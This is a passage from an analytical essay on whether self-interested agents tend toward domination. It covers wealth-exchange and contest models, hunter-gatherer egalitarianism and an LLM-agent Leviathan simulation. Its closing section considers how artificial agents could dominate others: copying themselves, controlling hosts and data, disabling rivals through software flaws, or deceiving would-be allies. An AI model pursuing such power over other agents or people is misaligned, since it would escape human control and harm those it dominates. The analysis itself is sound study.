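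Suppose two agents start with 100 each and the fraction is 20%. After the first trade, they have 120 and 80. The next trade is for 20% of 80, or 16, so if the poorer agent wins, they have 104 and 96. Each has won once, but the agent that won first is still ahead. An agent that is far behind multiplies its wealth by 1.2 when it wins and by 0.8 when it loses. Since 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, a win and a loss reduce its wealth by 4%.

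If any number of agents keep trading, one of them eventually holds almost all the wealth, because wealth stops moving only when the poorer agent in every pair has almost nothing left to lose. Yet neither agent has an advantage in any single trade. An agent's chance of ending up with almost everything equals its initial share of the wealth, so ten agents that start out equal each have a one-in-ten chance.

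Redistribution prevents one agent from taking everything, though it leaves some inequality. Suppose that after every trade a tax takes 1% of each agent's wealth and divides the money equally. With two agents and a total of 200, an agent that has fallen to 10 pays 0.1 and receives 1, a net gain of 0.9. It typically loses only about 2% of its wealth, or 0.2, by trading, so it recovers. The mathematician Bruce Boghosian and colleagues later found that one agent can still hold a large part of all wealth if richer agents have slightly better odds in each trade and this advantage outweighs the redistribution.

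The yard-sale model involves neither exploitation nor domination, because the odds are fair and no agent can interfere with another. It also provides little evidence about self-interest, since an agent that cares only about its average winnings has no reason to trade or to refuse, and a poor agent that cares about its most likely future should refuse. Exploitation or domination could arise later if the winner buys up something that everyone else needs, as in the earlier example of computing power.

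### Agents that trade for people

Two traders are unlikely to have equal chances of coming out ahead if one has a better negotiator. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. Anthropic's AI model, Claude, first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents based on Claude then posted offers, haggled and closed deals, with a budget of $100 per person. Nobody could step in once trading had begun.

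Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Employees actually exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus runs, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

People whose agent was Opus completed about two more deals than people whose agent was Haiku. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic cautions that these estimates may overstate the advantage if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities, because the agents chose which deals to make.

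Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave such instructions. The quality of the model mattered more than how selfish its user told it to be. Anthropic notes that this conflicts somewhat with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that prompting strategies affect how agents perform.

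The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus. Among the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, which is not significantly different from chance.

This was unequal bargaining but not a hierarchy, since the market lasted only a week, the researchers assigned the models at random, and no agent could interfere with another. Whether it was exploitation is less clear. Both sides agreed to every deal, but the people with Haiku didn't know that they had a weaker negotiator, and on Wertheimer's account hidden information can make a price unfair. In a real market, customers could switch to a better agent, but only if they could afford one and found out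 that theirs was costing them money. Wealthier users could also buy better agents and use the gains to keep doing so, which would give them the kind of advantage that brings back extreme concentration in the yard-sale model.

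## When armed rivalry ends in a single ruler

In the bargaining models, agents demand large shares but never seize anything. The economist Stergios Skaperdas points out that the self-interested person of standard economic theory likewise haggles hard over prices but never takes what he wants by force. In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes concluded that people without this restraint would be at war until they submitted to a single ruler.

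### Hobbes's argument and Rousseau's reply

Hobbes starts from rough equality. Even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or with help, so nobody can feel safe. When two people want the same scarce thing, each tries to "destroy, or subdue" the other (quoted in Econlib's *Is Leviathan Required for a Peaceful Order?*). Fear gives even someone content with a small plot a reason to strike first if a neighbour might attack. Others fight for glory. Econlib explains that Hobbes uses "war" to mean any situation in which people could break their agreements because nothing adequately protects them, even if they are not constantly fighting.

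Hobbes's solution is for people to "confer all their power and strength upon one Man" (quoted in Long 2019, *Escaping the State of Nature*). This sovereign punishes anyone who breaks an agreement, and the subjects may not depose him. Hobbes regards their submission as consent, even after a conquest. If a defeated man promises obedience to save his life, the promise binds him. Hobbes sees no important difference between this promise and a founding agreement, since people make both out of fear, either of the conqueror or of each other.

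Jean-Jacques Rousseau rejected this a century later. In *The Social Contract* (1762), he argued that giving in to force is an act of necessity and creates no duty to obey. He added that peace alone doesn't justify a ruler, because the Greeks trapped in the Cyclops's cave also lived peacefully while they waited for him to eat them. In an earlier work on inequality, he described government as something the rich proposed to protect their property and the poor accepted because they believed it would keep them free.

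Hobbes and Rousseau agree about how much power the sovereign has but disagree about whether his rule is legitimate. Nothing effectively checks him, so he dominates his subjects whether or not they agreed to his rule.

Hobbes's argument explains why frightened people might want a ruler, but not whether rivalry will produce one. *Public choice and the economic analysis of anarchy* (Powell and Stringham, 2009) surveys several later answers. The economist Gordon Tullock thought the people best at using force would overpower the rest and impose a government. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people paying private firms for protection until one firm became dominant. The political scientist Michael Taylor was more optimistic, arguing that people who expect to meet again can keep each other cooperating without a ruler, through strategies like tit-for-tat.

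People may also differ in what they want. *War or peace?* criticises earlier analyses for giving everyone the same preferences, even though Hobbes described both moderates, who prefer to cooperate, and dominators, who prefer to exploit others' cooperation.

### How much an advantage in fighting is worth

The economist Jack Hirshleifer treated the outcome as a question about the technology of fighting. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, uses "anarchy" for any situation in which rivals can take resources and defend what they hold, with no higher authority to restrain them. Hirshleifer's examples include gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, the California gold rush and the territories of animals. Each participant divides its resources between production and fighting. If two sides put *F*₁ and *F*₂ into fighting, the first side's share of the prize is

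*p*₁ = *F*₁^*m* / (*F*₁^*m* + *F*₂^*m*).

The exponent *m*, called decisiveness, sets how strongly an advantage in fighting effort increases a side's share of the prize. A side that puts in three times as much effort as its rival gets 63% of the prize when *m* is 0.5, 75% when *m* is 1, and 90% when *m* is 2.

The effect is larger if the sides fight repeatedly. Suppose that both always spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, and that the shares they win become their resources for the next round. The table shows the stronger side's share.

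| Decisiveness (*m*) | At the start | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 63% | 57% | 53% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 75% | 90% | 98.8% | 99.98% |

Each round raises the ratio between the two sides to the power *m*, so a ratio of 3 shrinks towards 1 if *m* is below 1 and grows without limit if *m* is above 1. Hirshleifer (2000) draws the same general conclusion, that success makes further success more likely and a single dominant power is likely in the long run unless decisiveness is fairly low.

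Besides low decisiveness, Hirshleifer's other condition for anarchy to last is that participants earn enough to survive, and fighting can use up most of what they have. *Dynamics of Military Conflict* (Beckmann and Reimer, 2014) analyzes a case where *m* is 1 and each of *n* identical rivals has 1 unit of resources. The rivals fight over whatever they haven't spent on fighting. In equilibrium, each spends (*n* − 1)/*n* of its resources on fighting, which is half with two rivals and 90% with ten. Each then receives 1/*n* units on average. If an agent needs 0.2 units to survive, this world can support five rivals but not six, even though peaceful agents would have 1 unit each.

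Higher decisiveness also makes this problem worse. By the same calculation, two rivals devote a third of all their resources to fighting when *m* is 0.5, half when it is 1 and two-thirds when it is 2.

If either condition fails, the result is either hierarchy or what Hirshleifer calls "amorphy", a formless scramble in which nobody holds on to territory or other resources. Highly decisive fighting therefore makes anarchy unstable but does not guarantee that anyone will rule.

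The prediction also changes if each side is a group whose members decide for themselves how much to contribute. In *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, Hausken (2006) finds that a mix of fighting and production can then remain stable even when decisiveness is above 1. Members are tempted to let others do the fighting, which limits how hard each group fights. A team of programs that each pursue their own interests might have this free-rider problem, but a single program running on many machines would not.

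### Why the poorer side may catch up

In the table of repeated rounds, both sides spend the same fraction of their resources on fighting, but a poorer side has a reason to spend more. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argues that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their relative position because they fight harder. A side that produces little loses little by diverting resources from production to fighting, and it can gain a lot by taking a share of what its richer rival produces.

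*The Paradox of Power* (Heley 2022) gives the model's equations. In the simplest version, everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, and fighting determines each side's share. The next table shows the equilibrium when the rich side starts with 80 and the poor side with 20.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Rich side's spending on fighting | Poor side's spending on fighting | Rich side's income | Poor side's income |
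|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 24.7 | 20 | 30.6 | 24.7 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 20 | 34.6 | 15.1 |
| 4 | 30.6 | 20 | 41.8 | 7.7 |

When *m* is 0.5, the poor side spends five-sixths of its resources on fighting, the rich side spends about a fifth, and they end up equal. As *m* rises, the poor side would like to spend more than it has. The rich side's advantage still shrinks from 4 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1 when *m* is 2, but grows to about 5.5 to 1 when *m* is 4. This fits Hirshleifer's conclusion that the richer side increases its advantage only if decisiveness is high enough. This threshold depends on how the model treats fighting effort, so an *m* of 2 can lead to one dominant power in one version and reduce inequality in another.

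*Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* analyses a variant in which two nations fight over an outside prize of fixed value. If they are equally skilled and *m* is 1, they do equally well as long as the poorer one has resources worth at least a quarter of the prize. If it has less, it can't match its rival. If both have less than a quarter, their rewards are proportional to their resources.

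Mutual disarmament isn't an equilibrium in this variant, even if both nations would prefer it, because the smallest effort wins the whole prize against an opponent that spends nothing. Peace can be an equilibrium if success depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts rather than their ratio, because a tiny effort then has little effect. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* finds that such a contest has exactly one equilibrium, which can be peace, submission, insurgency or war.

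### When there are many rivals

A contest decided by the difference in contenders' power can also favour a single ruler once there are many contenders. *Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2024) models family lines that inherit power, invest in gaining more and compete for resources. In the long run, either all the lines share power equally, a few do, or one holds it all. In large enough societies, equal sharing among all the lines breaks down and power becomes concentrated in a few.

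The incentive to invest explains much of this. In this type of contest, the benefit from a little extra power is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of winning. With two rivals, this number is the same for both, so the leader has no stronger incentive than the other. With 100 equal rivals, each has a 1% chance of winning and the number is about 0.01. If one rival's chance rises to 50%, the number rises to 0.25 for that rival and falls to about 0.005 for each of the others. The leader then has a strong reason to invest, and the others have little reason to try to catch up.

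Papazyan assumes that each generation is short-lived and that political competition is unchecked. The rivals also compete as individuals, which leaves out the possibility of 99 weaker ones combining against the leader.

In the 1990s, Robert Axelrod, who ran the prisoner's dilemma tournaments, published a simulation called the tribute model, which allowed for alliances. Ten actors sit in a circle, each with a random starting wealth between 300 and 500. Every year, three randomly chosen actors may demand tribute from a neighbour. The neighbour either fights or pays 250 (or everything it has, if that is less). In a fight, each side loses an amount equal to 25% of the other's wealth. At the end of the year, every actor earns 20.

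An actor pays only if fighting would cost it more than the tribute. It would refuse a demand from a neighbour with a wealth of 400, because fighting would cost it 100 and paying would cost 250. An actor needs a wealth of more than 1,000 to collect the full tribute on its own, and no actor starts with that much.

Actors also form commitments to one another. Commitment rises by 10 percentage points when one actor pays tribute to another or when they fight on the same side, and falls by the same amount when they fight on opposite sides. In later conflicts, actors support the side to which they are more committed and contribute wealth in proportion to their commitment. An actor that extracts tribute thus gains wealth and an ally, and several allied neighbours can jointly threaten a more distant actor.

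When Axelrod ran the model for 1,000 simulated years at a time, it usually did not settle down. Blocs formed, some with more than one powerful member, and their histories varied widely from run to run. Early wealth did not predict success, and even the strongest actor could collapse after its commitments to weaker allies drew it into costly fights. The model is therefore much stronger evidence that self-interested rivals can form blocs with strong and weak members than that one ruler ends up permanently in charge.

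In other models, conquest is more lasting. *The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) describes a world of many small kingdoms that fight incessantly. The eventual winner grows slowly and uncertainly at first, then much faster. *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State* (Levine and Modica, 2013) also finds a tendency towards one dominant power when stronger states have an advantage in conflict and outsiders have little influence.

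Whether a winner can absorb the loser's resources matters a great deal for artificial agents. An agent that breaks into a rival's computers and keeps control of them can use them in its next attack. But if the rival can restore its system from a backup the next day, the attacker may gain little lasting advantage.

### Why a secure ruler may take less

Once an agent rules, it must still decide how much to take. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a settled bandit takes less from its victims than a roving one. A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever it leaves will probably go to the next bandit. A bandit that settles down and keeps the others out can take part of the output every year, so it benefits when its victims keep producing. Olson's example was Feng Yuxiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s whose army suppressed roving bandits. People in his territory apparently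 much preferred him to the bandits, even though he taxed them.

Suppose, for example, that people produce 100 if they can keep everything, and that each percentage point of tax reduces output by 1. A tax of 50% then brings in the most revenue. People produce 50, the ruler takes 25 and they keep 25. If they expect a roving bandit to take everything, they produce nothing, and both they and the bandit get nothing.

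The settled ruler also has a reason to invest. With a 50% tax, it receives half of any extra output, so it will pay 10 for an irrigation canal if the canal adds more than 20. The subjects would benefit from any canal that adds more than 10, but the ruler has no reason to build one that adds less than 20.

Olson's argument requires the ruler to expect to stay in power. A ruler that expects to lose its territory next year has the same incentives as a roving bandit. The argument also requires the ruler to want what its subjects produce, which may not be true of an agent that can do their work itself.

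Even a secure ruler may take far more than it costs to keep the peace. Boyce and Bruner (2009) show that a king funded by taxes can eliminate conflict, but has an incentive to keep the surplus for himself. Levine and Modica find in a simple example that dominant states have inefficiently high taxes, high pay for officials and low welfare. *What Kind of Order Out of Anarchy?* finds that if several lords compete to sell protection, they can waste all the gains from it, leaving people no better off than with no state, or even worse off.

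A low tax doesn't mean the ruler dominates its subjects any less. Olson's bandit could raise the tax at any time, just as the kind master could become cruel, and it keeps the tax low only because that is profitable.

### Language-model agents that accept a sovereign

Programmers have tried to reproduce Hobbes's story with artificial agents. Long trained reinforcement-learning agents in a game modelled on the state of nature. They cooperated after Long gave them a way to take account of each other's learning, majority voting, and a sovereign that changed their rewards. Since Long built in the sovereign's powers, the result is evidence that a sovereign can bring about cooperation, but not that agents left to themselves would create one.

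In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) left more of the process to the agents. They placed nine agents, all based on the language model GPT-3.5, in a simulated world. Each agent started with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and ate 1 unit of food per day. Each day, an agent could farm, trade, donate, or try to rob another agent.

The victim of a robbery could resist or concede. If it conceded, it became the robber's permanent subordinate. The robber could then take any amount of its food or land, but was expected to protect it from other robbers. If the robber later conceded to another agent, all its subordinates came under that agent too.

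In all four runs with the standard settings, every agent eventually became subject to a single sovereign. In the run that Dai and colleagues describe in detail, this took 21 days. Across 85 runs, including many with changed settings, behaviour differed greatly before and after the agents had a common ruler:

| Share of all actions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted robberies | 39.1% | 3.7% |
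| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Accepted trades | 4.4% | 6.8% |

The fall in robbery fits Hobbes's account. The fall in resistance is less informative, because the rules did not allow a subordinate to resist its superior. Agents also made more trade offers but were no more willing to accept them. They accepted about a third before and 30% after.

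Under some other settings, a sovereign took much longer to emerge or did not emerge at all. One setting, called Top P, limits a language model to its more probable responses. When Dai and colleagues lowered it to 0.5, agents only robbed and resisted. The researchers had written the instructions so that the most probable choice would also be the most rational one. If so, more consistently rational agents were less likely to accept a ruler, which fits poorly with Hobbes's view that reason leads people towards peace. Dai and colleagues note that these agents might have submitted in longer runs.

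Shorter memories also delayed submission. Agents normally remembered their last 30 events. When they remembered only one, reaching a single ruler took more than 90 days on average, and some runs never produced one. This is probably because agents were instructed to resist unless they had already lost many times to the same robber, and an agent that remembers only one event can't know that it has. Changing the number of agents to 5 or 15, or how aggressive or greedy they were instructed to be, made little difference.

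The instructions also gave the agents much of their motive for fighting. They described each agent as self-centred, told it to seek status, and in one passage ranked glory above self-preservation. Scarcity alone can't explain the robberies, because all nine agents could have lived comfortably by farming peacefully. A farming agent's daily harvest is its land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1, so 10 units of land yield 5 units of food a day on average, five times what an agent needs.

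The sovereign was not much stronger than the others either. The simulation drew each agent's strength from a narrow range, and even the strongest of nine would typically win only about 64% of its fights with the weakest. In Hirshleifer's terms, fighting was not very decisive. The sovereign's advantage came from the rule that concessions were permanent. Each time an independent agent conceded, the number of independent agents fell by one and could never rise again. After eight such concessions only one would remain, so the rules would eventually produce a single ruler as long as independent agents sometimes conceded.

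Hobbes's ideas were also almost certainly in GPT-3.5's training data, and the instructions used some of his vocabulary, including "glory" and "commonwealth". The agents may therefore have been imitating his account. Neutral wording would help test this. It would be even more useful to let subordinates withdraw their obedience, as Axelrod's actors could when their alliances changed, and see whether the sovereign keeps its position.

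## How the weak join forces to keep groups equal

In *Artificial Leviathan*, the subordinates eventually outnumbered their ruler eight to one, but the rules never let them resist the ruler. Human hunter-gatherers faced no such restriction, and many of their small bands had no lasting rulers, even though members competed for food, partners and respect. These bands are the strongest evolutionary counterexample to the claim that self-interest leads to domination. However, hunter-gatherers also care about relatives and friends, so they are not purely self-interested in the sense used here. We need a formal model to tell whether purely selfish agents would also live without lasting rulers.

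### Boehm's reverse dominance hierarchy

In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that humans share the tendencies to dominate and submit that make the African great apes hierarchical. In his view, foragers stayed equal because the weaker members of a band formed one large coalition and held down anyone who tried to rise. He calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy.

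His best-known example comes from Richard Lee's fieldwork among the !Kung of the Kalahari. A !Kung hunter who has killed a large animal comes home and says he found nothing, or perhaps something tiny. When the others go to carry the meat back, they complain that he has dragged them out for a pile of bones. A !Kung healer told Lee that a young man who kills much meat starts to see the others as his servants, so they call his meat worthless: "In this way we cool his heart and make him gentle." Hunters also trade arrows, and the owner of the first arrow to hit the animal distributes the meat, so the best hunters don't always control who eats.

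Ridicule is one of the milder sanctions. *The evolutionary ecology of despotism* (Summers) lists the others that Boehm found across four continents: criticism, disobedience, desertion, overthrow, expulsion and execution. *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (Boehm, Barclay and colleagues, 1993) gives examples of execution. Aboriginal people in parts of Arnhem Land, in northern Australia, killed aggressive men who tried to dominate them. The Iliaura, another Australian group, got rid of a quarrelsome man by handing him over to a vengeance party from a neighbouring people. In South America, the Yaruro killed a "chief" who had made his own deals with outsiders. Such killings were feasible because a would-be ruler had no bodyguards or police. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, even one person could kill a bully by stealth at little risk.

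Other anthropologists had explained this equality without appealing to anyone's intentions. Nomads can't carry much property, for example, and people who often move between bands are hard to rule. Boehm replied that each of these explanations fits only some cases, since many settled gardeners and herders are also egalitarian. Summers adds that even when foragers have a temporary surplus, they usually divide it fairly evenly, which storage limits alone would not explain.

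Boehm searched much of the world's ethnographic literature for any useful report, instead of drawing a representative sample, because good reports were rare. Several hundred studies of foragers contained only a few detailed accounts of a band confronting someone who tried to take over. He attributes this partly to short field visits and partly to deterrence, since people who expect ridicule rarely boast. Both explanations are plausible, but a band would also have no recorded confrontations if nobody in it wanted to dominate.

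This equality applied mainly to the adult men who headed households, and husbands' power over their wives varied greatly from band to band. When a visiting scientist asked a man of the Ona, foragers in Tierra del Fuego, about their chiefs, he answered, "The men are all captains and all the women are sailors." Foragers also had high rates of homicide, mostly because men fought over women.

### How much a dominant can take

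A subordinate that can't defeat a dominant may still be able to leave. In the biologist Sandra Vehrencamp's *A model for the evolution of despotic versus egalitarian societies* (1983), this option limits the dominant, which can bias the group's resources or offspring in its own favour only until its subordinates would do better elsewhere.

As Summers describes it, the model has a single dominant member, which loses nothing by dominating. Members' average success depends on group size, and the total number of offspring does not depend on who is in charge. A subordinate can escape exploitation only by leaving to breed alone, and how much it loses by leaving depends on the journey and on how many rivals compete for breeding sites.

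Suppose two unrelated animals would raise 10 offspring together, while the dominant would raise 6 alone and the subordinate 3. To keep the subordinate in the group, the dominant must let it have at least 3, so the dominant can take at most 7. If breeding sites became scarce and the subordinate could expect only 1 elsewhere, the dominant could take 9. If the subordinate could raise 5 alone, the dominant would have to let it have 5 and would keep only 5 itself, fewer than the 6 it could raise alone, so the group would break up.

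Close relatives will accept less. Full siblings value each other's offspring half as much as their own. Suppose a subordinate could have 3 offspring by leaving, and the dominant would have 8 if it stayed and 6 if it left. The subordinate would then stay for only 2, because 2 plus half of 8 equals 3 plus half of 6. Self-interested agents don't value each other's success, so the least they will accept depends only on what they could get by leaving.

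Later versions of the theory also let the subordinate fight. Suppose sites are scarce, the subordinate has a 40% chance of winning a fight to the death, and the winner would raise 6 offspring alone. By fighting, the subordinate could expect 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 offspring, so the dominant must now leave it 2.4 instead of 1. Biologists call this extra share a *peace incentive*. A *staying incentive* is the share that keeps a subordinate from leaving. The ability to do harm can therefore protect an agent that has nowhere else to go.

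Animals fit these predictions only loosely. The review *The past, present and future of reproductive skew theory and experiments* found little support for the idea that group members adjust their shares of reproduction to differences in relatedness or fighting ability, though the theory did better at predicting differences between populations or species. *Unity and disunity in the search for a unified reproductive skew theory* (2013) defends Vehrencamp's approach as the most complete available but describes it as still largely untested.

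A dominant may even leave its subordinate more than the minimum. *A biological employment model of reproductive inequality* (Bowles and Hammerstein, 2023) discusses purple martins, birds whose older males let yearling males nest nearby and then mate with the yearlings' partners. A yearling can't tell which chicks are its own, so it feeds some of the older male's too. In the model, the yearling works harder if more of the chicks are likely to be its own, so an older male can have more surviving offspring by fathering a smaller share of the brood. Bowles and Hammerstein compare the older male to an employer who pays well because it can't check how hard people work.

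### When a bystander should help

A subordinate can leave or fight without help. Boehm's coalitions also need members to defend someone else, at some sacrifice and for no apparent benefit. In *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome*, the theorist Sergey Gavrilets found a selfish reason for members to do this.

Science Illustrated's *Are we hardwired to cooperate or bully?* quotes his example. Three individuals, A, B and C, each have one unit of food and produce a third of the group's offspring. A then takes B's unit. If an individual's success is proportional to the square of its food, their relative success is now 4, 0 and 1. C's share of the offspring falls from 33% to 20%, even though it still has its own food, because it now competes with a much stronger rival.

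In general, an individual with resources *R* gets a share of offspring equal to *R*^β divided by the sum of *R*^β over the group. This is Hirshleifer's contest formula, with β as the decisiveness. The next table gives C's share after the theft and the most food C should be willing to give up to prevent the theft for certain.

| Decisiveness (β) | C's share in a group of 3 | Worth paying | C's share in a group of 10 | Worth paying |
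|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 33% | – | 10% | – |
| 1 | 33% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.29 | 8.3% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 11% | 0.37 | 6.3% | 0.16 |

When decisiveness (β) is 1, C has no reason to care whether the others are equal. When β is higher, C gains by keeping them equal, and it gains more in a small group. So although high decisiveness helps a leading power pull away from its rivals, it also gives everyone else a stronger reason to stop that power.

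Gavrilets then ran a simulation to test whether this reason was strong enough for helping to evolve. It had 200 groups of ten individuals, who differed in strength. Each individual found 50 units of food during its life, and each time a second individual could try to take the food. A third individual saw the dispute and could join the owner's side. Helpers received none of the food, so they never benefited directly from a fight. Each individual inherited three thresholds for how favourable the odds had to be before it would fight as an owner, a bully or a helper.

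When there were no helpers and fights were harmful, weaker owners usually gave up their food, and a few strong individuals had most of the offspring. Helpers reduced bullying sharply in some settings but never eliminated it. Helping evolved more easily in small groups, when β was high, and when individuals could judge each other's strength accurately. It did not require kinship, reputation or returned favours.

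Helping evolved only when partners were far stronger together than apart. In the model, a coalition's strength is its members' average strength multiplied by *n*^α, where *n* is the number of members. If α is 1, two partners are twice as strong as one. Helping required an α of about 3, a demanding condition that makes two partners eight times as strong as one. An earlier model by Gavrilets, Duenez-Guzman and Vose (2008), in *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, uses an α of 2, the value in a classical law of combat, which makes two partners only four times as strong as one.

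On the other hand, only one bystander could help in each dispute. Gavrilets expects that allowing several would strengthen the effect, since more helpers would make winning easier. But it would also give each of them a reason to stay out and let the others take the risk, a problem that can't arise with only one bystander.

Weapons may have made it easier for the weak to help each other. Summers describes Paul Bingham's hypothesis that spears and other projectiles let many people attack one person at once from a distance, which spread the risk of retaliation and shortened the fight. Boehm similarly argues that hunting weapons made dominant individuals easier to kill.

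### Alliances that form suddenly

In the 2008 model, each individual has a level of affinity towards every other, which rises when they win on the same side and falls when they fight on opposite sides. When two individuals fight, each of the others has some chance of noticing, and those that notice are more likely to support the one they like better, without calculating whether helping benefits them.

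Coalitions can easily beat strong individuals in this model. Three individuals with a strength of 3 have a joint strength of 3 × 3² = 27, so they beat an individual with a strength of 10 in 27 out of 37 fights, or 73%. If their strengths simply added up to 9, they would win only 47%.

Gavrilets and colleagues found that small changes could cause a sudden shift from no alliances to at least one very strong one. Larger groups, greater awareness of conflicts and more lasting friendships made this more likely. Members of an alliance had similar success, regardless of how well they could fight. But members of different alliances could have very different success, so alliances did not necessarily make the whole group more equal. A single alliance of all members could emerge after several generations if newcomers inherited their parents' or role models' friendships.

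*The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies* reports a similarly sudden shift to equality in a model that gives language a larger role. These simulations make it plausible that better communication could turn a hierarchical group into an equal one. The 2008 model, at least, is weaker evidence about self-interest, because its individuals form friendships by fixed rules whether or not friendship benefits them.

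### Foragers who were not equal

Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, reviewed evidence from 34 regions and found that people without agriculture often lived in large, settled and unequal groups, some with inherited status. They dispute the view that nearly all humans lived as equals before farming brought chiefs to many regions, which would imply that self-interest and equality went together for most of human history.

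They also question whether recent foragers resemble ancient ones. Farmers and states had taken over many of the most productive places, including the Nile valley, and had changed the societies that remained. The Mbuti of central Africa got an estimated 60% of their calories by trading with farmers. Even the !Kung may have been less equal before the 1920s, when herders backed by a state took control of their land. Early reports describe !Kung leadership as hereditary and restricted to men, and the leaders as owners of the waterholes. A 1928 report describes the leaders as having considerable influence, but the anthropologist Lorna Marshall found that leaders in the 1950s could not force anyone to do anything. The equality Lee observed may therefore have arisen partly because outsiders had taken over the leaders' role.

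Singh and Glowacki's case is more indirect for the distant past. They take archaeological findings from 27 sites in Africa's Middle Stone Age to suggest that such societies existed throughout roughly the last 130,000 years. Part of their argument is that people then used rich coastal environments, and that recent foragers in rich, predictable environments have often been settled and hierarchical. This makes ancient inequality likely but does not show how common it was.

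Their pattern fits Vehrencamp's limit well. Whoever controls the best fishing site on a river can demand more from a family there, because the family would give up a lot by leaving, whereas a family that leaves a poor patch of desert can find another like it. Singh and Glowacki also note that some groups may have become mobile to escape political domination.

In *Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’*, the anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow argue that foragers in the highly seasonal environments of the last Ice Age deliberately alternated between equality and hierarchy. They therefore object to asking whether early foragers were one or the other. Some more recent societies on the North American Plains did something similar. They gave a police force the power to punish people during the great buffalo hunts, and that power ended with the hunting season. If people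 can take authority back every year, a ranking that looks strict in one season need not become permanent.

This evidence makes it hard to treat equality as the normal result of human self-interest. But egalitarian bands existed in many environments, so the strong version of the opposite claim, that self-interest almost always leads to domination, still fails. Singh and Glowacki's work is more relevant to the moderate version, because it suggests that domination becomes more likely where some people control a rich resource that others can't easily replace.

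### When the group does the dominating

A band that can stop any bully has a lot of power over each of its members. Boehm describes levelling as a kind of hierarchy, in which the weak actively dominate the strong. A majority that can ridicule, expel or kill a lone member more or less at will also seems to dominate that member in Pettit's sense.

Such groups also punish people who aren't seeking power. An Inuit band in northern Canada ostracised the anthropologist Jean Briggs, who lived with them as an adopted daughter, because she could not control her anger. The !Kung treat stinginess as a serious offence. Killings for sorcery are even harder to defend, since the victim may have done nothing. Boehm excluded such killings among the Gebusi of New Guinea from his evidence because the killers may not have been deliberately targeting aggressive people.

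Two things can limit this power. Every member of the coalition may be its next target, so each has some reason to insist on clear standards. A frightened member can also leave if another band will take them in. Neither safeguard protects people outside the coalition, such as wives in bands where only the men count as equals. Levelling therefore prevents a strict ranking among the coalition's members, but it can leave in place domination by the group and within households.

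### Whether artificial agents could do the same

No experiment described so far gave artificial agents all the means that foragers had to keep their groups equal. The agents trained by Rachum and colleagues met only in pairs, and those in *Artificial Leviathan* could not withdraw their obedience. Applying Boehm's, Vehrencamp's and Gavrilets's conditions to artificial agents is therefore mostly inference.

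**Similar ability to do harm.** Almost any adult forager could kill any other, but an artificial agent may have thousands of times as much computing power as its neighbours, or an administrator's password that they lack. A rival that can copy itself is even harder to beat. Suppose nine equal agents combine against one rival, and the square law from the 2008 model applies, so their joint strength is 81. If the rival is a single agent ten times as strong as each of them, they win 89% of the time. If it uses the same resources to run ten ordinary copies of itself, its strength is 100 and they win only 45% of the time. The copies form a coalition of their own, and may have no reason to leave the fighting to each other. It is unknown whether the square law holds for conflicts between programs. Numbers might offer little protection, because an attacker that finds a flaw in a widely used program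 could simultaneously disable every agent that runs it.

Similar strength is not enough either, since it did not prevent a single ruler in the *Artificial Leviathan* experiment.

A forager can leave by walking to another camp, but a program needs another computer to run on, permission to use it, and usually its stored data. If one agent controls all of these, the others would gain almost nothing by leaving, and in Vehrencamp's model the controller could take nearly everything. The controller might not need to offer the generous terms in Bowles and Hammerstein's model either, because software can often record exactly how much work a subordinate does.

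Designers can improve what agents get if they leave by letting them take their data with them and by keeping several hosts in competition. Simulations in *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) give some support for this, as they found that cooperation can survive among agents of unequal power when agents can avoid the bullies. But for many language-model agents, the user decides whether the agent leaves, so leaving may depend on whether the user notices that the agent is doing badly.

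**Easy communication.** Artificial agents can exchange thousands of messages in the time it takes a human band to hold one conversation, which makes coalitions easier to form. A message might be enough to arrange the kind of joint refusal that would have freed the lower class in Axtell and colleagues' bargaining model. But an agent could promise to join and then keep accepting the smaller share while the others lose out by refusing. Strong agents can also use messages to recruit allies, and one agent with many accounts can pose as a crowd.

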